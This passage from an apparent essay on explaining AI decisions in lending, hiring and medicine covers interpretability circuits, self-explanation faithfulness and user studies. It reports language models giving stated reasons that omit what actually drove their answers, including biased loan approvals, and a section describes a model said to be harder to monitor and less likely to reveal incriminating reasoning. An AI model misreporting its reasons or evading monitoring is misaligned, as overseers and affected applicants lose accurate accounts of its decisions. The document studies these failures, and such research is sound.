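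The study was more useful for finding a specific fault. TabPFNv2's predictions depend on the order of the columns, so a prediction can change if a lender lists income before debt rather than after it. No lender could justify refusing someone because of column order. Reordering the columns typically changed accuracy by about 3 points, and by 8 on one data set. Without knowing how the model judges borrowers, Biloš and colleagues traced the effect to particular weights and set them to zero. This made the predictions exactly the same under certain kinds of reordering, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

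### Features and graphs in language models

Language models take in free text, so they don't have even a fixed list of inputs. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so neurons are poor units for stating a hypothesis. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce what a layer does using many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. They call these units sparse features, and many respond to something a person can name.

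*WASD* (2026) describes how Circuit Tracer, a tool from the AI company Anthropic, builds on this idea. It substitutes an interpretable replacement model for parts of the original and draws an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to one output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the strength of each arrow in the graph as

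strength = activation of the source feature × its influence on the target

A feature with an activation of 2 and an influence of 0.4 on the next one thus contributes 0.8. Researchers can then test hypotheses drawn from the graph by intervening on the original model. In one task, the model must name the capital of the state that contains a given city. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found small sets of neurons that encode the intermediate steps, and changed the model's answer by altering those neurons. This is an advance over a list of influential words, which could not include the state because the question never names it.

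The graph leaves several things out. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), the replacement model freezes attention, so the graph doesn't explain why the model drew on particular words. People also have to group and label the features, which the paper tries to partly automate. The features never reproduce a layer perfectly, either. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to models that generate images, includes error nodes in its graphs for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. An arrow from an error node means that some of the output came from an unidentified source.

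Each graph also covers only one prompt. If a company used a language model to assess written loan applications, a graph might show that mentioning a career break lowered one applicant's score. It wouldn't show whether career breaks lower scores in general, so it has the same limitation as other explanations of single decisions.

Nanda and colleagues found that five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the addition network's scores over every possible input. There appears to be no comparable figure for a large language model. Researchers can measure how much of one output a graph accounts for, but nobody can list all the texts such a model might receive, and success on selected prompts is weak evidence about the rest. Most successes so far have been on narrow tasks that researchers chose because they expected a clear answer.

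### Networks trained to be sparse

Another approach is to train the network to be easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models whose training forces most weights to zero, so that each neuron has few connections. On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar training loss. The circuits were sufficient for the tasks and also necessary, since removing only them from the network severely damaged performance.

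*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights and finds that a substantial fraction of those remaining in such models have a meaning that people can describe and test, which isn't true of ordinary dense models. But one weight may take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so a reader who understands every weight would still have to work out how they combine.

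Training a new sparse model doesn't by itself explain the dense model a company already has. The 2025 work on weight-sparse models connects the two with bridges, which are simple conversions between their internal representations. The bridges are trained together so that a mixture of layers from both models still works. If the bridges are good enough, a circuit in the sparse model could be evidence about the dense one. An auditor would then have to check both the circuit and the bridges, since an error in either could make the explanation false.

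### Many circuits in one network

All of this work assumes that there is a particular computation to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's standards identify just one. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to calculate XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first input is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

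Méloux and colleagues first looked for circuits, parts of the network that can compute XOR on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then listed every way to interpret each circuit's neurons as logical steps consistent with the neurons' activity. This produced about 536 interpretations per circuit, or some 45,500 in total.

Then they worked in the other direction. They started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. Both algorithms got perfect scores, in 159 different placements. So even interventions, the main advantage of looking inside the network, did not single out one algorithm.

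As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, so models that have to use their capacity efficiently may have fewer interpretations. But Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

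*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) shows a related problem in 30 networks trained to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All of them were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Even perfect knowledge of a network's behavior therefore doesn't establish how the network produces it.

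### Replies to non-uniqueness

Méloux and colleagues say these problems may be limited to toy networks, but insist that someone would have to show why they disappear in larger ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* finds alternative circuits in real language models, more often for uncertain answers than for confident ones. This is partly reassuring, but if credit models behave the same way, applicants near the cut-off would get the least settled explanations, and they have the most reason to contest a refusal.

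Others would choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) accepts that simplicity helps but points out that many incompatible circuits remain after selecting for it. In one of its examples, the two simplest explanations are mirror images, so simplicity can't decide between them. It also considers the realist view that a network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not researchers can prove which. Even if that is true, realists still need evidence to identify the algorithm.

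A pragmatist accepts several explanations of a model as long as they help people predict and control it. This seems right for a developer who wants to fix a fault, and the repair of TabPFNv2's dependence on column order is a good example. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues, however, that success on a test task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the test but fail in the cases that matter. An explanation given to a refused applicant also has to be true, and an explanation can be useful to a developer without being true.

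Disagreement between analyses also causes practical problems. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that the circuit researchers find can change substantially when they swap their examples for equivalent ones or paraphrase the prompts, and it proposes a method with stability guarantees. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers a company that files a circuit as evidence with a regulator. It varies seven defensible choices in the analysis and concludes that the evidence isn't robust to those changes. It also finds that the resulting circuits aren't functionally interchangeable, so a company couldn't claim that they all describe the same mechanism. A company that runs many analyses could file the one that suits it, much as it could choose among SHAP's settings.

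However, non-uniqueness is less damaging to rule transparency than it first appears. All the circuits and interpretations in the XOR network compute XOR. Someone could also build a second network for the lender in which one neuron detects applicants with a steady income and high debt, another detects those with neither an income nor a guarantor, and the network approves everyone else. The first network's neurons detect grounds for approval and the second's detect grounds for refusal, but both networks give the same output in all eight rows. An applicant who wants to know the rule therefore has no reason to care which one the lender uses.

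Researchers can't check a circuit from a large model on every input, so they test it on a sample, and two circuits that agree on the sample may imply different treatment for people outside it. *Certified Circuits* cites findings that explanations can look faithful on the data used to discover them and fail on other data. Circuits can also differ in their intermediate steps. If one circuit in a recruitment model estimates the applicant's sex and an equally good one doesn't, an auditor can't tell whether the model uses that estimate.

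An auditor could still use a circuit to decide which combinations of inputs to test. For example, if a neuron seems to respond to guarantors only when income is missing, the auditor could submit applications that vary those two inputs. If the outputs change as expected, the auditor has found part of the lender's rule, even if many other circuits would have suggested the same test.

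## Asking a language model to explain its own decision

A language model can write reasons for its own decision, without a separate explanation method. A lender could give it a loan application, ask for a decision and then ask for the reasons. Employers can screen CVs the same way, and *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes public agencies adopting language models to do more with fewer resources. The reasons come in plain text, which the legal experts questioned by State and colleagues wanted from a bank. But a model trained to produce plausible text can write a plausible reason that does not reflect how it reached the decision.

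### Reasons before and after the answer

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far. Reasoning that the model writes before its answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, can therefore influence the answer, but an explanation requested afterwards can't.

Researchers can test a chain of thought by editing it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. If a serious mistake in the reasoning leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably reached the answer some other way. But a chain of thought can be incomplete even if the answer depends on it. A model might need to write down its calculation of a person's debt ratio, while the person's name, which the reasoning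 doesn't mention, affects whether the model calls that ratio acceptable.

A model's explanation of its decision, requested afterwards, is evidence of the rule it followed only if the facts it mentions are the ones that influenced the decision. Researchers can check this over many cases, and they can check a chain of thought the same way.

### Changing one fact

The standard test is to change one fact in the input, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. If it does, the model's explanation should mention that fact. Suppose a language model follows the lender's rule and refuses the applicant in row 3. An explanation that mentions only the debt fails the test, because changing the income would also reverse the refusal.

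Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a score that also penalises mentioning facts that made no difference. Each fact falls into one of four groups:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the decision | a | b |
| Doesn't change it | c | d |

correlation = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

A score of 1 means that the model mentions exactly the facts that change its decisions. A model that mentions every fact, or none, scores 0. If each row of the table has 100 facts and the model is correct on 83 in each row, it scores 0.66.

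The test fails when a decision has two independent grounds. Suppose an agency refuses a benefit to someone who has too much in savings and also lives outside the area. Changing either fact alone leaves the refusal in place, so by this test neither had any influence, although both are good reasons for the refusal.

### Hints in exam questions

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues applied the test to chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added cues to prompts, for instance by arranging the worked examples so that the correct answers followed a positional pattern. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the models' reasoning didn't mention them.

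In 2025, Anthropic tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The researchers added six kinds of hints, such as a suggested answer, to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily complete.

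Young repeated the test on twelve models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These rates depend partly on the classification method, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Some of that gap may be due to the brevity of the final answers, but a refused applicant would normally see only those.

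Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, compared the reasoning of eleven models with what they wrote when questioned afterwards. The models mentioned hints unprompted in 20.7% of trials but confirmed noticing them in 99.4% when asked. Mehta concludes that they see the hints and choose not to report them. The evidence for this is weak because the 20.7% includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and had no reason to mention it, and because the follow-up question practically suggests its own answer.

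When Mehta instructed the models to report hints, they always did, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2% of the trials that contained none. Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so a truthful statement that there was no hint may have counted as a false report.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That is reasonable if faithfulness only requires the stated reasons to be real. But an explanation that is faithful in this sense doesn't help someone who was refused because of a fact the model left out.

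### Job applications, loans and diagnoses

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts such as an applicant's name, religion or writing style affect a language model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning. They ran seven models on 1,336 CVs paired with job descriptions, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. A language model suggested facts that might matter, and the researchers generated pairs of applications that differed in one of them. They reported a fact if it shifted decisions significantly in one direction and the tested model cited it in no more than 30% of the pairs with different outcomes.

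Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when their application listed a minority religion, a net difference of about 90 approvals in 2,500. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs of applications where the decision changed. In one pair, it said creditworthiness outweighed the debt-to-income ratio in one application but called the same ratio an insurmountable problem in the other, so the refused applicant would have read an ordinary explanation about debt.

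The other effects were similar in size, between 1.5 and 6 points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race effects favoured minority applicants. Two models also preferred loan applications written in a formal tone, by 3.3 and 4.4 points, an effect few people would think to test for.

The method probably misses many biases. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, they detected 85% of the hidden biases. They also count a fact as disclosed if the model mentions it only to dismiss it, so a model could falsely call a fact irrelevant and still pass. Grok 4.1 Fast often dismissed demographic details in loan applications this way, describing them as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting".

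More fundamentally, the test detects only a net shift in one direction, so it would miss an input that helps some applicants and hurts others equally often, as steady income does in the lender's model.

A US lender can break the law by omitting a fact from a refusal notice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) quotes the official commentary on Regulation B, which forbids lenders that use a scoring system to leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. A 2026 rule removed the regulation's effects test, which concerned practices with discriminatory effects, but kept the duty to give reasons and the ban on treating people differently on prohibited grounds. If an applicant's religion made the difference between approval and refusal, a notice that listed only debt would conceal a violation of that ban.

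Results for one model may not hold for its successor. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared fourteen models on more than 24,000 paired job applications each. Among OpenAI's models, one from 2023 favoured White applicants by 2.12 points, one from 2024 favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and one from 2026 showed no significant gap. Arcuschin and colleagues tested models from 2025, whose developers have since released newer ones, so an employer would have to repeat the test on whichever model it uses.

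In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions from a medical licensing exam. Each model listed five clinical concepts as the basis for its answer, and the researchers deleted them from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The rate was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). Bolla and colleagues take this as a sign that models get the right answer by shortcuts and rationalise it afterwards.

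A more innocent explanation is that a well-supported diagnosis rests on several findings and should survive the loss of one. The test may also pick up noise. When the researchers reworded the questions but kept every clinical detail, the answers changed in 22.5% of cases, an unweighted average across the six models. Deleting a supposedly important concept had about the same effect as rephrasing, so it is hard to tell from this experiment which concepts mattered.

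### Predicting the next decision

An explanation that leaves out some influences may still help people predict how the model will treat similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this for 18 models on seven data sets, including ones on heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs. Each model decided a case and explained its decision. Five other models then predicted its decision on a real case that differed in at most two facts, first without the explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

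gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 30%, because 9 of the 30 percentage points of error are gone. The models' gains ranged from 11% to 36.5%. These gains are the best evidence here that self-explanations contain information about a rule. They also concern new cases, which matter most to people planning an application. But most of the prediction errors remained, and 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. A human reader might do better or worse than these five models.

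### Training models to describe themselves

Several groups have tried to train models to explain their decisions more accurately. Cheah and colleagues inserted words or a user's opinion into questions and recorded whether the model's decision changed. They first trained two small models to predict which insertions would change their own decisions. The models learned to do this, but still didn't mention those insertions when explaining their decisions.

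The researchers then rewarded the models for mentioning an insertion when, and only when, it had influenced them. The correlation between mentioning an insertion and being influenced by it rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on question types not used in training. But learning to report one kind of insertion helped little, if at all, with the other. A lender who trained a model to disclose the influence of customers' opinions couldn't assume it would disclose the influence of their names.

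*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of behaviour. The researchers had one model look for odd responses from another and edit the prompts to find the causes. In one case, a model misstated the range of a computer function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigating model renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The researchers then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own response. Training improved the predictions, and the improvement carried over to new behaviours and to hints in exam questions.

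Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The larger of two models became more accurate at recognising when a hint had caused its answer (from 0.59 to 0.68), but the smaller one didn't improve. On other behaviours, the trained models' explanations helped weaker models make predictions but misled stronger ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong. This is a serious limitation for a refused applicant, who usually doesn't know which yes/no question to ask and so needs an open-ended explanation.

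Results can be better when researchers know the rule in advance. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) describes models that had learned particular weights for the attributes of the options they chose between. The models could report those weights accurately, and further training improved their reports, including those about other kinds of decisions.

It is unclear whether a model has access to information about itself that an outsider lacks. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) argues that it can have such access, and Mayne and colleagues found a model's own explanations more useful than those of other models, even stronger ones. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a finding that models predict their own randomness setting no better than they predict other models' settings. Karvonen and colleagues trained a model and an outside model on the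 same evidence about the first, and the outside model predicted the first model's behaviour just as well.

These findings may be compatible. The same learned tendencies probably shape both a model's decision and its explanation, which would give the model an advantage over an outsider even if it can't observe its own workings. An outsider who saw enough of the model's decisions could explain them equally well. If so, asking the model is a convenient way to get a hypothesis about its rule, but someone still has to test that hypothesis against its decisions.

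### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

A newer model's reasoning can be less revealing than an older one's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI adds that the evidence comes largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall.

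This makes a readable chain of thought a doubtful foundation for long-term oversight, though it doesn't show that Astra gives false reasons for ordinary decisions about loans or jobs. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared that other companies would extend a design feature of Astra until people could no longer read models' reasoning at all. Auditors could still change the facts of a case and compare the model's decisions, because that test doesn't depend on what the model writes.

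### Holding someone to a stated reason

People also fail to explain their own decisions accurately. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) recounts an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan in which CVs with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than otherwise identical CVs with Black-sounding names. Few of the recruiters would have given the name as their reason.

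Peters argues that people who give a reason come under pressure to act on it next time. Mayne and colleagues give an example of a model that didn't act on its stated reason. They gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When they swapped the sexes, it swerved and killed the men. The model had no record of its first answer when it gave the second. An official's stated reason, by contrast, stays on file, and a colleague or an appeal body can point to it in a later case.

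The institution that uses the model can still commit itself to the reasons it gives. Before a lender sends a rejection letter citing high debt, it can rerun the application with low debt and run other applications with equally high debt. If the decisions don't fit the stated reason, the lender can withhold the letter or change the decision. It could also record the reasons it gives and test each new version of the model against them. An applicant could then hold the lender to its stated reason.

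Public bodies must also show that the reason is lawful. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that compares the reasons in Californian food-assistance notices with the statutory rules. This could catch an agency that cites a condition the law doesn't contain, but it can't establish that the cited reason, even if lawful, produced the decision.

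Leonelli proposes taking the decision away from the language model. The model would only extract facts from an applicant's documents, and a separate structure written by people would apply the eligibility conditions and record which ones the applicant met. Officials could then state and defend the conditions. However, the model might still misread a document, or read it differently depending on the applicant's name.

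Letting the model write the explanation would bring back part of the problem. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), an exact set of rules made the decisions and language models only explained them. Even among the explanations that gave people a valid way to reverse a refusal, 23% were incomplete. The models also did worse when there were four or more reasons. An agency with such rules could avoid these omissions by printing the list of unmet conditions instead of having a model write the explanation.

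## What people learn from explanations in experiments

To hold a lender or a hospital to account, somebody has to know enough about its model to object to what the model does. An explanation helps with this only if its readers learn something from it, and even an inaccurate one might help them. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, grant critics such as Rudin that post-hoc explanations only approximate a black box and don't reproduce how it reaches its outputs. But they argue that these explanations still give doctors a better grasp of how a system behaves, make teams of doctors and AI more accurate, and help doctors justify their decisions. Experiments can test these claims because they are largely about how explanations affect the people who receive them.

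### Predicting what the model will do

People who understand how a model behaves should be able to predict its outputs. In a forward simulation test, participants see a new case and its explanation and try to predict the model's output. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and Yin in which explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change if its inputs changed.

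*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a less encouraging study by Colin and colleagues, which used several sets of images. The study found no clear link between how accurate the explanations were, by the usual measures, and how well people predicted the model's outputs. On some sets, more accurate explanations went with worse predictions.

Images are a poor test of explanations, because people can often recognise what is in a picture without understanding the model. Baer and colleagues therefore used abstract curves. They told 200 online participants, all with a university degree, that an AI sorted the curves into Class A and Class B. In fact they had simulated the AI, which put a curve in Class A if it had a peak in one short stretch and in Class B if it had a dip there. The stretch was in a different place on each curve, and the rest of the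 curve rose and fell at random by similar amounts, so participants needed the explanation, a coloured band like those that attribution methods produce, to find the right stretch.

Each participant practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's decision on 20 more without it. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups, which differed in how far the band overlapped with the right stretch:

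| Overlap with the right stretch | Average share of correct predictions | People who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

When the band was 30% out of place, people did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, and moving it further made no clear difference. It is unclear from the experiment whether an error of 15% matters, because the drop from 69.0% to 62.5% might be due to chance.

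Even with perfect explanations, only 23 of 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 curves right, a score that guessing would produce about 0.6% of the time. Many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of the 23 successful predictors could name the rule, while nine described a wrong one and two gave none. Some of these 11 may have known more than they could put into words. But anyone who wants to contest a rule has to be able to state it, and just over a quarter of the people with perfect explanations could do so.

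The band marked the region the AI used but not whether its output depended on a peak or a dip there, so participants had to work that out. Similarly, the scores in a SHAP chart don't show how the inputs combine.

Real credit models follow much more complicated rules than this simulated AI, so success rates might be lower for them. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment measures how much errors in an explanation hurt performance, but not how people would have performed without one. The overlap figures are not fidelity scores, so they can't be used to determine how closely a surrogate has to match its model.

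### Feeling informed

Baer and colleagues also asked participants whether they understood how the AI worked. In the group with perfect explanations, 59% agreed that they did, as did 40% and 37% of the two groups that predicted hardly better than chance. Across the experiment, participants' ratings of the explanations correlated only weakly (at most 0.24) with how well they predicted. A lender that asked applicants whether its explanations were clear would learn very little about whether they had understood them.

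Many studies nevertheless measure this feeling. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research on clinicians, singles out one experiment as the most rigorous. Among its 118 participants, none of them experts, those who received counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction than those who received LIME or a type of heatmap. But the instruments the review lists are questionnaires. One is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Baer and colleagues adapted for their own study while noting that nobody had validated it psychometrically. Hatherley and colleagues themselves mention a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which explanations that gave no insight into a recommendation produced about as much reported trust as real ones.

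Some professionals want explanations that match their own views. In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, seven clinicians asked for explanations that fit the way they already think, and a senior neonatal doctor preferred one method because it "fits with my ground truth". Four valued plausible explanations that could reinforce or challenge their view. The preference for agreement is risky because a reassuring explanation would leave out something like the lender's odd treatment of people with a steady income.

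People can sometimes judge whether an explanation helps them. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated the age of a pregnancy from ultrasound images. The estimates of participants who called the AI's explanations helpful tended to improve when they had those explanations.

### Noticing that a model is wrong or biased

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations expose a biased model in a randomised study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes the study. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They read cases of acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About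 half saw only a model's ratings of these three diagnoses, while the rest also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the ratings were based on. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. For example, one rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over.

Without any model, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. It changed as follows:

| Model shown | Accuracy with ratings only | Accuracy with ratings and heatmap |
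|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and adding heatmaps raised it by about 2.3. That gain could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps may have undone some of the harm, but clearly not all of it.

The heatmaps failed even though they showed evidence of the bias. For patients over 80, they highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To detect the bias, a clinician had to notice the highlighted bones, remember that bone density falls with age, and conclude that the model was relying on the patient's age instead of the lungs. Like the coloured bands on the curves, the heatmaps showed only a location, and the reader had to infer the rule.

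Hatherley and colleagues, who don't cite this study, concede that explanations can't reliably reveal when a model relies on a misleading correlation, but maintain that explanations can still help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. The evidence for this is mixed. In one 2023 study they cite, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice. In another, by Vered and colleagues, explanations sometimes made people defer to the AI more.

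In the task closest to lending, people predicted others' incomes from tables of data. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports that in this experiment, by Chen and colleagues, explanations based on input features tended to increase reliance on the AI when it was wrong. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, on diagnosing genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, reports a result in the opposite direction. After a wrong prediction, participants' confidence fell by an average of 0.154 if they saw an explanation and 0.056 if they didn't, but the standard errors were too large to rule out chance.

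### Deciding better with an explanation

Whether people decide "better" with AI help depends on what they are compared with. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of human-AI collaboration, compares people who have AI help with people working alone and, where the data allow, with whichever performs better alone, the person or the AI. Neither comparison isolates the effect of an explanation. To do that, an experiment also needs a group of people who see the AI's output without an explanation.

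In the ultrasound study, participants' estimates were off by 23.5 days on average when they worked alone and by 15.7 days when they saw the AI's estimate. Adding explanations reduced the error slightly but not significantly, and some participants did worse with them. The AI by itself was off by 9.4 days, so participants would have done better on average by copying its estimate.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports a similar pattern among 35 neurosurgeons, who read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added. The gain from adding the heatmap wasn't statistically significant, and practice may account for part of it because each surgeon worked through the three conditions in sequence.

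The main evidence for the claim that explanations make doctors more accurate comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner and colleagues, 2024). According to Hatherley and colleagues, radiologists who looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI's output came with a heatmap than when it did not. The radiologists with heatmaps also had higher precision, meaning that a larger share of the lesions they reported were real.

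This benefit is real even if the heatmap doesn't reproduce the model's workings. The heatmap probably helps by showing radiologists which part of the image to check for a lesion themselves. If so, they learn something about the patient but not much about the model. A loan officer can't use an explanation this way, because nothing in an application shows directly whether the applicant will repay.

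Explanations can help lay people too. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) asked 4,302 online workers to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. The researchers randomly gave each worker no AI help, an AI's prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. The explanations improved performance. The workers could also check the AI's answer against the text of the report.

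Reviews of the medical research don't find a consistent benefit. Of 13 studies of performance in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, five found that clinicians did better with explanations than with unexplained AI, six found no difference and two found that they did worse. This count ignores the size of the studies and of their effects, but it may not be possible to average the results. *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* is presented as a meta-analysis but pooled no effect sizes because the tasks, data and outcomes differed too much. The quality of the research is also a problem, since the review that covers the neurosurgeons rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

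Hatherley and colleagues accept that more research is needed to establish when explanations help. They suggest ways to stop people from deferring to the AI, such as making doctors record their own judgement before they see its recommendation, or showing them several recommendations or explanations at once. However, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a review that includes 20 papers on explanations, reports that showing people several types of explanation at once increased their mental load.

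### Justifying a decision

The claim that explanations help doctors justify their decisions is harder to test by experiment. Hatherley and colleagues accept that knowing how a model reached an output doesn't show that the output is right. They propose that doctors combine post-hoc explanations with information about who designed the system, how the designers tried to avoid bias and how reliable the system has been. This would be a better justification, but its strength seems to come mostly from the reliability figures, which a doctor could cite without a post-hoc explanation.

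Hatherley and colleagues also argue that a good justification needn't give the real reason for a decision. Suppose a manager rejects an upgrade to the company's technical infrastructure, citing a lack of money, but really fears that the change would affect their own role. The lack of money is still a good reason to reject it. Hatherley and colleagues admit that such justifications can't guide action, because the manager would reject the proposal even if the money became available.

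A refused borrower can have the same problem. For example, the model would still refuse the person in row 8 after they paid off their debt. The argument applies better to doctors, since a doctor who makes the final decision can have their own grounds for it. It doesn't help people whose application a model has effectively decided, because they need to know what that model responded to.

### Lay people, professionals and auditors

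Wrong explanations seem to do the most harm to people who know least about the subject. Baer and colleagues describe an experiment by Morrison and colleagues in which misleading explanations made people, particularly non-experts, worse at identifying birds. In another experiment, by Spitzer and colleagues, people given wrong explanations of architectural styles also did worse when they later worked without the AI. Correct explanations helped the lay readers of radiology reports and made little difference to the neurosurgeons, but the two groups' tasks were too different to show that lay people benefit more.

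None of these experiments tested auditors, who can do more than read an explanation if they have access to the model. An auditor could have compared the biased model's pneumonia ratings for patients just under and just over 80, which the clinicians could not do. The legal experts whom State and colleagues questioned also had only the explanations to work from.

Most of the participants weren't making real decisions. Jabbour and colleagues based their cases on real patients, but the clinicians' answers affected nobody's treatment. In some of the eight more reliable studies in the imaging review, clinicians used the systems in practice. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Jesus and colleagues, who called it an "application-grounded evaluation", meaning a test with domain experts on a real task. In some cases, people in that study performed worse with explanations than without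 them.

None of these experiments explained to people a decision about their own loan, job or parole, so they provide only indirect evidence of what a refused applicant would learn. The applicant is more like the participants who saw the curves than like the radiologists, because the applicant has to infer a rule from the explanation and can't check the model's answer independently.

### Shifting the blame

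Explanations may also affect whom people hold responsible. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that post-hoc explanations can shift blame away from the designers of a system. Some of it may go to the system itself, because a system that appears to give reasons looks like someone who acted on them. Some may go to the decision subjects, for the following reasons:

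1. People tend to hold someone responsible for a system's decisions if that person understands the system and can influence what it does.
2. Developers offer post-hoc explanations, and counterfactuals in particular, as a way for decision subjects to understand a decision and get a different one next time.
3. Decision subjects therefore appear to have control over the outcome, and appear partly to blame if it is bad.
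4. This control is often illusory, because the explanation may be misleading or may name something the person can't change.
5. Designers choose which explanations people receive, so they can encourage the illusion to protect themselves.

The lender could shift blame in this way without saying anything false. Both counterfactuals for the applicant in row 3 are true, but the one about debt makes the refusal look like a result of how they managed their money, while the one about income makes it look like a fault in the lender's rule.

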